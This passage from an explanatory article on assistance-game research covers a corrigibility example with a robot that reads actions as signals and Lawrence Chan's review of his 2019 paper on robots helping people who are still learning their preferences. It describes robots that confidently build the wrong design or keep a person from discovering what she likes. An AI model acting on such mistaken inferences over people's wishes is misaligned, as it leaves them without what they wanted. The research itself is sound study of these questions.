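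The paper calls this robot corrigible, in the sense that the person can always steer it to the shape she wants. The block example suggests that reading actions as signals can make a robot less responsive to people when its model of them is inaccurate, although the paper argues that it makes the robot more responsive even then. Suppose that 20% of people want A, the rest want B, and everyone builds as they would alone. The simpler robot always completes B, which satisfies 80% of people. The signal-reading robot satisfies everyone who wants A, but half of those who want B happen to start at the side, and it builds A for them with complete confidence, so it satisfies only 60% of people overall. If people do know the convention, it satisfies everyone. Like the code in the cooking game, the method works well only when both partners know it.

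### Lawrence Chan looks back

In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* (2026), Lawrence Chan reviewed his own contribution to the theory, a 2019 paper about a robot helping someone who is still learning what she likes. At each step, the human suggests one of several options, the robot takes that option or a different one, and the human finds out how good it was. The robot doesn't see how good the option was and has to infer it from her suggestions. Chan considers the main result to be that a robot can stop a person from ever discovering her preferences if it ignores that she is still learning.

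Suppose Ann's first cup of tea was stale, so she asks for coffee from then on. A robot that takes this as her settled preference will keep serving coffee. Chan and colleagues proved that if a person usually suggests whatever has been best so far, a robot can correct this mistake by occasionally trying something else, at a rate that falls towards zero, without ever stopping completely. Ann would then eventually get good tea. If the robot experimented with probability 1/t on day t, for example, it would do so about seven times in the first thousand days.

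Chan still thinks the central idea is right, but he worries that the paper's setting was too simple to be interesting. The paper also never showed how to build the idea into a practical algorithm, because it relied on deep reinforcement learning to solve the whole problem. He is more pessimistic about the field, saying that nobody in AI safety has really built on the paper, that assistance games were too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings, and that the theory was not very fruitful either.

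AssistanceZero is a partial counterexample, since its setting is fairly complicated and it works with real people. Chan wrote that his paper would have been much stronger with data from real people, even in a toy setting. The Minecraft study has such data, but it doesn't test his idea, because Laidlaw and colleagues gave each participant a finished design to build, so participants didn't have to discover what kind of house they wanted.
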